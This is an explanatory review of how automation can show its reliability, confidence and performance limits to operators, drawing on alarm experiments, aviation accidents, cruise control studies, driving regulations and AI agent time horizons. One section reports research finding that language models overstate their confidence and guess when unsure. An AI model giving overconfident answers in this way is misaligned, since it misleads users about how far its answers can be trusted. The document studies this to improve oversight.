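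Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order chemicals while an automated system checked containers and alerted them to possible faults. With the ordinary alarm, 43% of alerts were genuine. The likelihood alarm gave the same number of alerts but split them into full alarms, of which 88% were genuine, and warnings, of which 29% were. Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more and did better at both tasks with it. They did best when they could also look up the data behind an alert.

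In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), participants who could not look anything up responded to about 70% of ordinary alarms, 99% of full alarms and 31% of warnings. People still ignored alerts when they had likelihood alarms, but the alarms led them to ignore the alerts that were more likely to be false.

In a second experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues added a version with two levels of warning. Each of the three systems produced 68 alerts in 100 trials, about 29 of them genuine.

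| System | Alert | Number | Share genuine | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the ordinary alarm. They took fewer unnecessary actions with both likelihood alarms but did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. As the table shows, this is because the 52 warnings in the three-stage system covered about 15 faulty containers, and participants ignored most of those warnings.

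Ignoring the warnings was sensible in the experiment, because participants lost two points for either a miss or an unnecessary repair. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a plant where a miss could cause an explosion. It would be better for operators to act on full alarms at once and check warnings, which requires a quick way to check. Wiczorek and colleagues also note that participants treated yellow warnings almost like the all-clear. An ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well as the four-stage system.

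More alert levels do not always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots did no better with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one. Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that this study tested likelihood alarms, because the levels showed how close other aircraft were. A nearer aircraft makes an alert more urgent, but not necessarily more likely to be correct.

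### Labels that changed behaviour without improving it

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on advice about uncrewed vehicles. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others might spot them, allowing for conditions such as rain. An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was correct in 75% of missions. Students had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

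For 67 of the students, the Recommender also showed whether it was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and arranged the missions so that the Recommender was right exactly that often. Each label appeared on half the missions. Every student also used two displays. One showed how the Recommender weighted the factors, and the other added its calculations for both vehicles.

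Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not. With the sparser display, the hit rate was 87% with labels and 85% without, and with the fuller display it was 91% in both groups. The correct rejection rate was 72% or 73% in all conditions. *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixes a summary table in the original article that swapped the hit rates for the two displays.

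The students had not ignored the labels, as the results by label show.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 60% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

When the Recommender's confidence was high, students accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. The confidence labels shifted students' response bias but did not significantly change their sensitivity. The fuller display did not reduce this effect, although the researchers had hoped low confidence would prompt students to study the calculations more closely.

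Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bartlett and McCarley that also found no benefit. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that showed its certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage. None of these formats improved their use of the aid.

### When to accept, reverse or decide by hand

Part of the disagreement between the pilots' study and the 2024 experiment comes down to arithmetic. An operator choosing between two options can do one of three things with low-confidence advice. Accepting it succeeds as often as the advice is correct, and reversing it succeeds as often as the advice is wrong. Deciding by hand succeeds as often as the operator would without help. For 100 pieces of low-confidence advice, the expected numbers of correct decisions are:

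| | Pilots' study | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 25 | 60 |
| Reverse it | 75 | 40 |
| Decide by hand | Depends on the pilot | About 83 |

Reversing low-confidence advice helped in the pilots' study, where "low confidence" meant "probably wrong", but hurt in the 2024 experiment with students, where it meant "probably right, though less certain". Each confidence label needs to correspond to a probability that the advice is correct, and operators need to know whether that probability is above or below 50%.

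The 83% comes from the students' practice missions, which they completed without the Recommender. Given that figure, a reasonable rule would be to accept highly confident advice and decide the other missions by hand. In 100 missions, this rule would give 45 correct decisions from the 50 highly confident cases and about 41.5 from the rest, or 86.5 in total. Accepting all the advice would give 75, and deciding every mission by hand about 83.

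The students' own results work out to about 82 correct decisions in 100 with the sparser display and no labels, and about 83 with labels. With the fuller display, they made about 86.5 with or without labels. The rule would therefore have helped students with the sparser display but added nothing for those with the fuller one, who could already find errors by examining the calculations.

Students with the sparser display already decided correctly on about 81% of "somewhat confident" missions, almost as well as they had done by hand. More than half of their shortfall came from the highly confident missions, where they decided correctly about 86% of the time but would have reached 90% by accepting every recommendation. In 50 such missions, they caught about three of the five wrong recommendations but rejected about five correct ones. Their checking would have been worthwhile only if accepting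 a wrong recommendation were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The operator is as accurate on low-confidence cases as on practice cases. The researchers assigned the labels at random among correct and incorrect recommendations, but a real aid is often unsure about cases that people find hard too.
- The confidence is calibrated. If the aid were right in only 80% of its highly confident cases, students would do better by hand there as well.
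- The operator has time. Students took about 14 seconds per mission in practice and had nothing else to do.
- Both kinds of mistake cost the same. Accepting confident advice unchecked means that nobody catches the confident errors.
- The operator stays in practice. Someone who works by hand on only half the missions may gradually lose the skill that makes the rule work.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar rule in an online experiment on fact-checking. An AI estimated the probability that a statement was true. The best policy they found let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other statements, along with its estimate. Withholding the estimate made no statistically detectable difference. The AI helped little with the statements it was unsure about, and the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI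 and people.

People who had to judge the confident cases themselves did worse than the AI alone, even though they could see its estimate. This resembles the students' second-guessing of highly confident advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but overrated their own knowledge. Showing the estimate did significantly improve accuracy when people had to make every decision. A three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", was predicted to work about as well as exact probabilities, and a second round of the experiment confirmed this. This is somewhat encouraging for designers of graded alarms, though checking a statement online is much less demanding than running a chemical plant.

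### Confidence in language models

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, which provides a kind of confidence measure even when it isn't displayed. On multiple-choice questions, developers can compare the probability of the chosen answer with how often that answer is correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 makes this comparison for part of a standard exam. After initial training, the model was very well calibrated, with an average gap of under one percentage point between probability and accuracy. The gap exceeded seven points after further training to make the model a useful assistant.

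Most users never see these probabilities. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% and were overconfident. Models also overstated their confidence on OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), a test of short factual questions with a single correct answer, although larger models did so less.

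In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation for why language models guess when they are unsure. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly scores higher on average by guessing. Developers who train for high scores therefore encourage guessing. Deducting points for wrong answers would remove that incentive.

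These figures come from older models and mostly from questions with short answers. An organisation that wants to display a model's confidence has to test the model's calibration on the questions its own users ask, and test it again after each new release. Long answers are harder to assess, because a single percentage for a page of advice doesn't show which sentence is doubtful.

Users also judge confidence from the writing. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers from several models with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

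The researchers then changed the wording to sound more doubtful when the model's internal confidence was lower. Participants' estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is more than the labels achieved for Tatasciore's students, probably because most of the students could check the advice themselves. Participants who could not judge an answer themselves had more to gain from wording that reflected the model's confidence. The method depends on how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy, so adding doubtful wording at random would not help.

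*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the sources gave the answer little support. It also notes that chat logs record what users type next, but not what they believe or decide. A company therefore cannot tell from its logs alone whether a user took a fluently worded mistake seriously.

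A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is a weak substitute for confidence information because it applies equally to every answer. Participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) rated advisory paragraphs that carried AI disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants rated the disclaimers' influence as moderate, at 3.25 out of 5. That level of trust would be reasonable if the advice was good, so researchers would have to compare ratings of correct and incorrect advice to tell whether participants were overconfident.

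*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites evidence that persistent disclaimers and highlighted expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance, though the effects vary between tasks and users. It also points out that people looking for health information often lack the knowledge to check an answer. Without that knowledge, they cannot reliably decide for themselves when the system's confidence is low. The useful decision for them may be whether to ask a language model at all, which depends on how reliable it is for that kind of question. If it is poor at calculating drug doses, for example, the display should refer the user to a pharmacist before giving an answer.

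## Showing how close the automation is to its performance limits

A reliability figure for drug doses or sepsis alarms doesn't show whether the system is about to reach its limit in the current case. An approaching limit is particularly hard to see with a controller, which is automation that holds something steady by correcting every disturbance. As with the leaking tank, the readings stay normal while the controller applies more correction. The controller's authority is the most correction it can apply. Once it has used all of its authority, it can't hold things steady, and the operator has to take over when the disturbance is largest.

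### China Airlines 006: a minute at the limit

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs this process from the flight recorder. On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later the engine flamed out, and the engines on the left wing then pushed the nose to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could keep the wings level only with the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable surfaces on the wings. As it did so, the control wheel turned to the left.

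| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Until about 10:14, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, looked close to normal, and the heading had changed by only about 4°. The captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. The wheel was the only other sign that the situation was getting worse, but pilots did not normally include it in their instrument scan, and the captain did not have his hands on it. Sixty-seven seconds after the autopilot had reached its limit, he disconnected it to lower the nose faster.

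NTSB investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. They still gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. They thought the crew had more than enough time to respond, since control was lost over three minutes after the engine problem began. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight.

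A gauge showing the autopilot's remaining authority might not have saved the flight. The attitude indicator is beside the airspeed indicator, yet the captain did not notice the bank on it until he disconnected the autopilot. A silent gauge elsewhere in the cockpit would have had to compete with the falling airspeed for his attention. This case supports using a warning that interrupts the crew, at least as a supplement to a continuous display.

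### American Eagle 4184: half a second of notice

An autopilot can also reach its limit almost instantly. On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 propeller aircraft, was circling in icing conditions over Indiana, waiting to land in Chicago. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), a ridge of ice built up on the wing behind the inflatable boots that break ice off its front edge. During a descent the crew retracted the flaps, and the autopilot raised the nose to keep to the selected rate of descent. The airflow then separated from the wing near the right aileron, which forced the ailerons over. About half a second after they began to move, the autopilot disconnected as they were rapidly deflecting to 13.43° out of a possible 14°. The NTSB found that holding the wings level required 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. The aircraft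 crashed within about 25 seconds, killing all 68 people on board.

A gauge of aileron position would have been almost useless here, because the position barely changed until the last half-second. The relevant limit was the angle at which air would stop flowing smoothly over an iced wing. Ordinary stall warnings use a fuselage sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the air and are set for a wing of known shape, so they miss the effect of ice. NTSB investigators described a newer probe that measures pressure just above the wing and can directly detect the airflow separating from it. The manufacturer had tested one on an ATR 72 in January 1994, nine months before the crash.

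The flight recorder also showed that drag rose slightly about 24 minutes before the aircraft first rolled and again about 6 minutes before, probably because of ice. A system that compared actual drag with the drag of a clean aircraft might have given the crew minutes of warning, though it would also have had to ignore harmless films of ice.

The investigators disagreed about what the crew should have known. The French agency BEA blamed the crew for staying in known icing conditions, against company policy. According to Warwick's report on the dispute for FlightGlobal, the NTSB held instead that an explicit warning in the flight manual about unexpected autopilot disconnections could have prevented the accident. On both views, the crew needed to know about the limit before the flight.

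### From a limit to a usable warning

The two accidents suggest a procedure for designing this kind of information.

1. **Name the limit.** The 747's autopilot could turn the wheel 22.9° and could not apply rudder. "May disconnect in severe conditions" is too vague to measure anything against.
2. **Find a variable that changes early enough.** Wheel angle moved for more than a minute before the 747's autopilot reached its limit, but on the ATR 72 the equivalent variable moved for half a second. Designers can check this by replaying recorded incidents.
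3. **Calculate the margin.** With the wheel at 7°, the 747's autopilot had 69% of its authority left. At 20° it had 13%.
4. **Convert the margin to time.** Operators need to know whether they have long enough to act. In the half-minute up to 10:13:10, the wheel turned 13°. At that rate the remaining 2.9° would have lasted about 7 seconds, but it actually lasted about 33 because the wheel slowed down. The display should therefore present such a forecast as an estimate.
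5. **Choose a continuous display, a threshold warning or both.** A continuous display lets operators learn what normal looks like and notice a trend. A threshold warning reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Its threshold has to leave more time than the operator needs.
6. **Tell the operator what to do.** On the 747, a useful message would have been to apply left rudder until the wheel was nearly centred. "Autopilot near limit" could have prompted the crew simply to disconnect it. When the captain did that, the wheel returned to centre within about four seconds and removed the correction that had been slowing the roll.

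Suppose the 747 had sounded a warning when the autopilot had used half its authority. If the wheel turned at a steady rate after the engine flamed out, the warning would have come at about 10:12:50, roughly 50 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and two minutes before the captain disconnected it. The designer would have to find out how often the autopilot uses half its authority in ordinary turbulence. Requiring the wheel to stay past the threshold for a few seconds would remove some false alarms but delay the warning slightly.

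### A cruise control example

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead by adjusting the throttle and brakes. It usually brakes far less hard than the car can, so a driver may need to take over even though nothing has failed. The braking needed to avoid a collision is

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The required deceleration is the steady deceleration that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap closes, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. If a car is closing at 15 metres per second on a vehicle 60 metres ahead, it needs 15² / 120, or about 1.9 m/s². A system that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² has about 37% of its braking capacity left. It reaches its limit when the gap has shrunk to 15² / 6, or 37.5 metres, which takes 22.5 / 15, or 1.5 seconds, if the car doesn't brake.

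| Time without braking | Gap | Required braking | Share of the system's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 1.9 m/s² | 63% |
| 0.5 s | 52.5 m | 2.1 m/s² | 71% |
| 1.0 s | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² | 83% |
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 3.0 m/s² | 100% |
| 2.0 s | 30 m | 3.8 m/s² | 125% |
| 3.0 s | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² | 250% |

Because the margin shrinks faster and faster, a display that extended the change over the first half-second in a straight line would forecast another 1.6 seconds before the limit when only one second remained. On the 747, the same method would have predicted the limit too early. When designers know the equation, as they do here, calculating the time from the physics is safer.

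The driver can brake much harder than the cruise control. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the driver must be braking fully by about 3.1 seconds. A warning at the system's limit leaves about 1.6 seconds for the driver to look up, understand and brake. A warning at 80% of the limit leaves about 2.2 seconds, but it will also sound in many situations that the system could have handled.

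The formula badly underestimates the braking needed when the vehicle ahead is braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. When it starts to brake, the closing speed is still zero, so the formula gives a required braking of zero and the display shows a full margin. But the front car will stop in 75 metres, which leaves the rear car 120 metres to stop. That requires a deceleration of at least 3.75 m/s², more than the system can deliver. A better calculation would include the front car's deceleration, which the sensors first have to measure.

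A margin display cannot account for a vehicle that the system has not detected. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a study of adaptive cruise control owners in which only two participants knew that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. The display would show an empty road where such a vehicle stood, so drivers have to learn about this limit in advance.

### Making the limits of cruise control visible

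Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a continuous display of this kind and tested it in a driving simulator. It showed a single yellow shape on a small screen on the dashboard. Three quantities controlled the shape:

- Time headway, the gap divided by the driver's own speed, set its vertical position. The shape moved down the screen as the driver got closer.
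- Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, set its height. The shape grew taller as a collision became more imminent.
- The difference in speed between the vehicles set its width.

The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was catching up or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked the limits. If the shape crossed the sloping lines, the situation required more braking than the system's maximum of 0.28 g, about 2.7 m/s². The colour faded towards grey in rain, and the shape froze whenever the sensor lost the vehicle ahead.

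Twenty-four drivers took part, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two with cruise control available and two without. During the drives, they listened to information about restaurants and answered questions about it. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control. In rain, the sensor failed for up to about five seconds at a time.

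In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and kept a safer distance. They had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. They also answered the restaurant questions faster, although in traffic this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra information evidently didn't overload them.

The display gave no significant benefit when the sensor failed in rain. Many drivers had already switched the cruise control off, so there were only 46 braking responses to analyse. Seppelt and Lee also thought that the fading colour made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen. A frozen shape is a poor signal of failure anyway, because the shape also stays still when the gap is steady. Displays that depend on the same sensor as the automation should show clearly when they have lost their data.

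The researchers concluded that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but their experiment did not compare the two, because the drivers without the display had no crash warning either. The cruise control could fail 44 times in a single drive, often enough to keep drivers alert. Seppelt and Lee argue that the display might help more on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers become complacent. It is equally possible that drivers would stop looking at it after months of uneventful use.

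Their later paper, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), compared continuous feedback with discrete warnings and again favoured continuous feedback for helping drivers understand and use an imperfect cruise control. Most cars should probably have both, with a continuous display for drivers who are watching and a sound for those who aren't.

### Showing a car's uncertainty

For some driving systems, no single variable such as required braking shows how close they are to their limits. A car that steers itself through snow, for example, depends on how well it can detect the lane markings, other traffic and the edge of the road. Designers have therefore tried displaying the car's overall estimate of whether it can handle the conditions. This estimate resembles confidence in a single recommendation, but it changes continuously with the conditions.

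In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself in snow. One group saw a continuous indication of the car's ability to keep driving itself. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, spent more time looking away from the road, and trusted the system less than the other group did.

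*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a simpler symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They were also more aware that the system could fail and, unlike Helldin's drivers, rated the system as more trustworthy. Both displays improved takeovers but moved trust ratings in opposite directions, so trust was again a poor guide to whether a display helped.

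The extra time that Helldin's drivers spent looking away is a benefit if the display always shows when the car is becoming less able to drive itself, but a danger if the car can fail without its uncertainty rising, because the drivers have stopped making their own checks. An experiment in which the display was sometimes wrong would be a harder and more useful test.

How early these displays must react depends on how long drivers take to resume control. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to nearly 20. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without urgency in a simulator, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver with a hand on the wheel may not yet understand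 the situation. Gold and colleagues (2013) observed that drivers given less warning responded sooner but drove worse.

### Operational design domains and two UN regulations

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its manufacturer built it for. These can include the type of road, speed, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic. A system might be designed only for motorways with clear lane markings, speeds up to 60 km/h and no heavy rain. The system may still work outside this domain, but the manufacturer no longer claims that it can do its task.

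Some boundaries are easy to express as time remaining. If a car's map shows a motorway exit two kilometres ahead, the car will reach it in about 55 seconds at 130 km/h (36 m/s). There may be less warning of roadworks that appeared overnight, because the car may not detect them until they are within range of its camera.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on suitable roads and drivers may stop watching until the car signals them to take over. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must detect when it has to hand back control and then issue a "transition demand", a visual signal combined with sound or vibration. The demand must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It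 must wait at least 10 seconds before doing so, unless there is a severe failure.

If the car knows about a boundary in advance, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres during the 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the most the regulation allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres, so the demand has to come at least about 520 metres before the exit. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in experiments, but the slowest drivers took longer, so the car must also be able to stop by itself.

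UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must describe the system's boundaries, and the car must inform the driver when it detects a boundary that prevents it from assisting. The car must also monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they aren't. Drivers need to keep watching because the system may not detect every boundary.

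Both regulations mainly cover the system's status and the moment of handover. Neither requires a continuous display of the remaining margin, such as Seppelt and Lee's. A manufacturer could meet the signalling requirements with a system that appears fully capable until the handover demand begins, as the 747's autopilot did.

### Systems whose limits nobody has written down

The engineers who built the 747's autopilot chose its 22.9° limit and could therefore have displayed it. A system trained on examples has no such number to display. Its developer can state that the training images came from European roads in daylight, but that doesn't show whether the system can handle a wet road at dusk.

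One approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to identify inputs unlike the training data. The simplest method uses the system's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017) that image classifiers tend to assign lower probabilities to their answers when the input is unfamiliar or the answer is wrong. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the training examples, or train several models and check whether they disagree.

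These methods can fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they had trained on. A detector that relied on this estimate would have treated the house numbers as familiar.

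Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always difficult. A delivery robot may easily get through a purple door even though it has never seen one, yet fail to get through a familiar glass door. An unfamiliarity score therefore isn't a margin in the sense used for the cruise control. Without comparing scores with actual failures, nobody can say that a score of 0.7 leaves a margin of three seconds, or even a smaller margin than a score of 0.6.

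False warnings accumulate quickly when a detector runs all the time. A detector that examines 10 camera images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them gives six false warnings a minute. The designer could require five flagged images in a row, but this delays a real warning by about half a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. It also removes fewer false warnings than it would if errors in different images were independent, because successive images are nearly identical and the detector may wrongly flag an odd-looking lorry in all of them.

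A detector that misses a problem can do more harm than having no detector if the operator has learned to stop monitoring when there is no warning. Developers should test for misses under conditions they did not use to tune the detector, and publish the types of condition it missed. For the worst of these, a fixed rule may work better. For example, a robot that cannot detect glass doors can stay out of corridors that have them.

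### Robots that assess their own competence

A robot that plans ahead can estimate whether it will complete a particular job. *Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea by dividing a robot's "self-confidence" into factors that the robot can assess separately, including whether its model of the world is valid, whether its planning software is good enough for the task, and how likely the outcome is to be acceptable.

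The robot simulates the task many times and compares the results with a standard that the operator sets. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to finish each delivery with at least 10% of its battery left. If the robot does so in 170 of 200 simulated deliveries to a distant ward, its estimated chance of success is 85%. The operator can then choose a nearer delivery or charge the battery first. This estimate is more useful than the robot's overall record because it accounts for the current battery level and destination.

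The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulation's. If the robot's model doesn't include a newly laid carpet that doubles the energy it uses, all 200 simulations will be too optimistic. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) addresses this with a method that compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions while it works. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the robot reassesses its chance of success and reports the result.

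In tests on simulated and real navigating robots, the method responded to unexpected observations. A low threshold triggers frequent simulations that take up computing power, but a high one leaves the operator with an out-of-date estimate. On the carpet, the robot would detect the battery draining faster than predicted and could report the problem while it still had enough charge to return. Some limits give no such sign, for example when the robot's sensors don't detect a glass door.

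### Task length as a limit for AI agents

AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a series of actions, tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR measures this by giving agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The agent itself may take much more or less time.

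A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. The model with the longer 50% horizon was therefore not the better choice for someone who needed an 80% success rate. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 95% success gives a task length of about two minutes, but METR's data are too noisy for that figure to be more than an illustration.

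Time horizons have since grown quickly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure partly reflects the limits of the test.

A time horizon can help a manager decide which jobs to give an agent and how often to schedule a check. But it describes a model's average performance on METR's tasks, and in a particular run an agent may fail a ten-minute task because of a missing file or complete a two-day one without trouble. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell from a clock counting up to the horizon whether the current run was going wrong.

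A display can show some limits that apply to a single run. One is the context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. If an agent's window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has used 150,000 and adds about 5,000 with each step, it has room for roughly 10 more steps before the software has to discard or summarise earlier material. The display can show that number and suggest saving the task's requirements in a file before that happens. Counts of failed tests and repeated commands are less precise, but a supervisor can use them to decide when to stop the agent and look at its work.

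## Combining the four kinds of information on one interface

Someone supervising a coding agent might want to know how many steps remain in its context window, why it has just repeated a command, which tasks it tends to get wrong and how often it succeeds at jobs like the current one. All four would fit on one screen, but the supervisor can read only one at a time, usually while doing other work.

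Skraaning and colleagues expect that revealing everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators. They cite electronic stability control in cars, which works well without showing the driver what it is doing. It compensates when a car loses traction and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no decision to make about the system, so an explanation would only distract them from the road.

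### Four places for information

Suppose one person supervises ten hospital delivery robots, and the screen shows four items about each. If an item takes two seconds to read, checking all 40 takes 80 seconds. A battery warning that appears just after the supervisor has looked at it could go unread for more than a minute. If the screen instead showed one bar per robot, and each bar took half a second to read, the check would take five seconds.

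The interface can show the other information only when something happens or when the supervisor asks for it, or that information can move to a briefing before the shift or a debriefing afterwards.

| Place | What suits it | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | Quantities that change continuously | Battery left after the current delivery | The supervisor stops looking |
| Appears on an event | Anything that needs action soon | "Stopped by a trolley. Move it." | Too many interruptions |
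| On request | Details that only some decisions need | The planned route | Nobody asks |
| Briefing or debriefing | Facts that change slowly, and records of what happened | The robots cannot detect glass doors | People forget it, or it goes out of date |

Information that serves a single purpose may have to appear in several places. Information about reliability, for example, mostly belongs in the briefing, but a sudden drop in reliability calls for an immediate message.

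When an interface has two messages to show, it should first show the one that leaves less time to act. If a robot has stopped on a ramp because of a trolley and its brake is close to slipping, the supervisor needs the brake warning before the explanation of the stop.

One kind of information can also make another misleading. A confidence figure of 90% is reliable only under conditions like those in which the developer checked it. If the display shows "90% confident" beside "outside operating conditions", the operator has to work out which to believe. It would be better to show only the limit.

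Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, has proposed "displacing" transparency in time, which means moving some of the explanation to before or after the task. An operator who had to follow all of the automation's reasoning as it happened would gain little from having the automation. Human teams avoid this problem by agreeing on plans beforehand and discussing events afterwards, so they can say little during the task.

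For the robots, a briefing might mention that a lift is out of service and that deliveries to the top floor will take a longer route. The detour won't look abnormal to the supervisor, and the screen won't need to display an explanation each time. A briefing helps only with events that someone foresaw and that the supervisor still remembers hours later. A debriefing also depends on what people record, and the log entry before the Lion Air crash was incomplete.

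### What the reviews found

In an early review of the experiments, published in 2020, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft compared SAT with another model of transparency and examined five studies. Transparency seemed to help people use automation accurately and perhaps improved their situation awareness. Pupil size in one study suggested that it might also increase workload. Adding more information did not consistently improve performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that another review of five studies, two of which were also in the first review, found the evidence for the models incomplete or inconclusive.

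Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. Overall, results tended to be better with more transparency, but this depended on what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Better decisions in three studies and no effect in another; no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
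| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with two exceptions |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure |

Information probably helps operators most when they can use it to make a decision. This supports starting the design from the decisions operators have to make, although the comparison between studies is loose because they also differed in equipment, participants and measures.

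Only two studies found that transparency raised workload. In one, each look at the display lasted longer when it showed extra symbols about an autonomous squad member. In the other, by Guznov and colleagues, people supervising a robot as it followed a track rated the work as more demanding when the robot sent longer messages. The increase was mainly in physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

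A shorter message in that experiment was roughly "I see an obstacle on the left, so I will turn right", and the longer version added "in order to avoid a collision". The addition improved neither situation awareness nor performance, perhaps because people could already guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle. Designers can often reduce overload by cutting what the operator would infer anyway.

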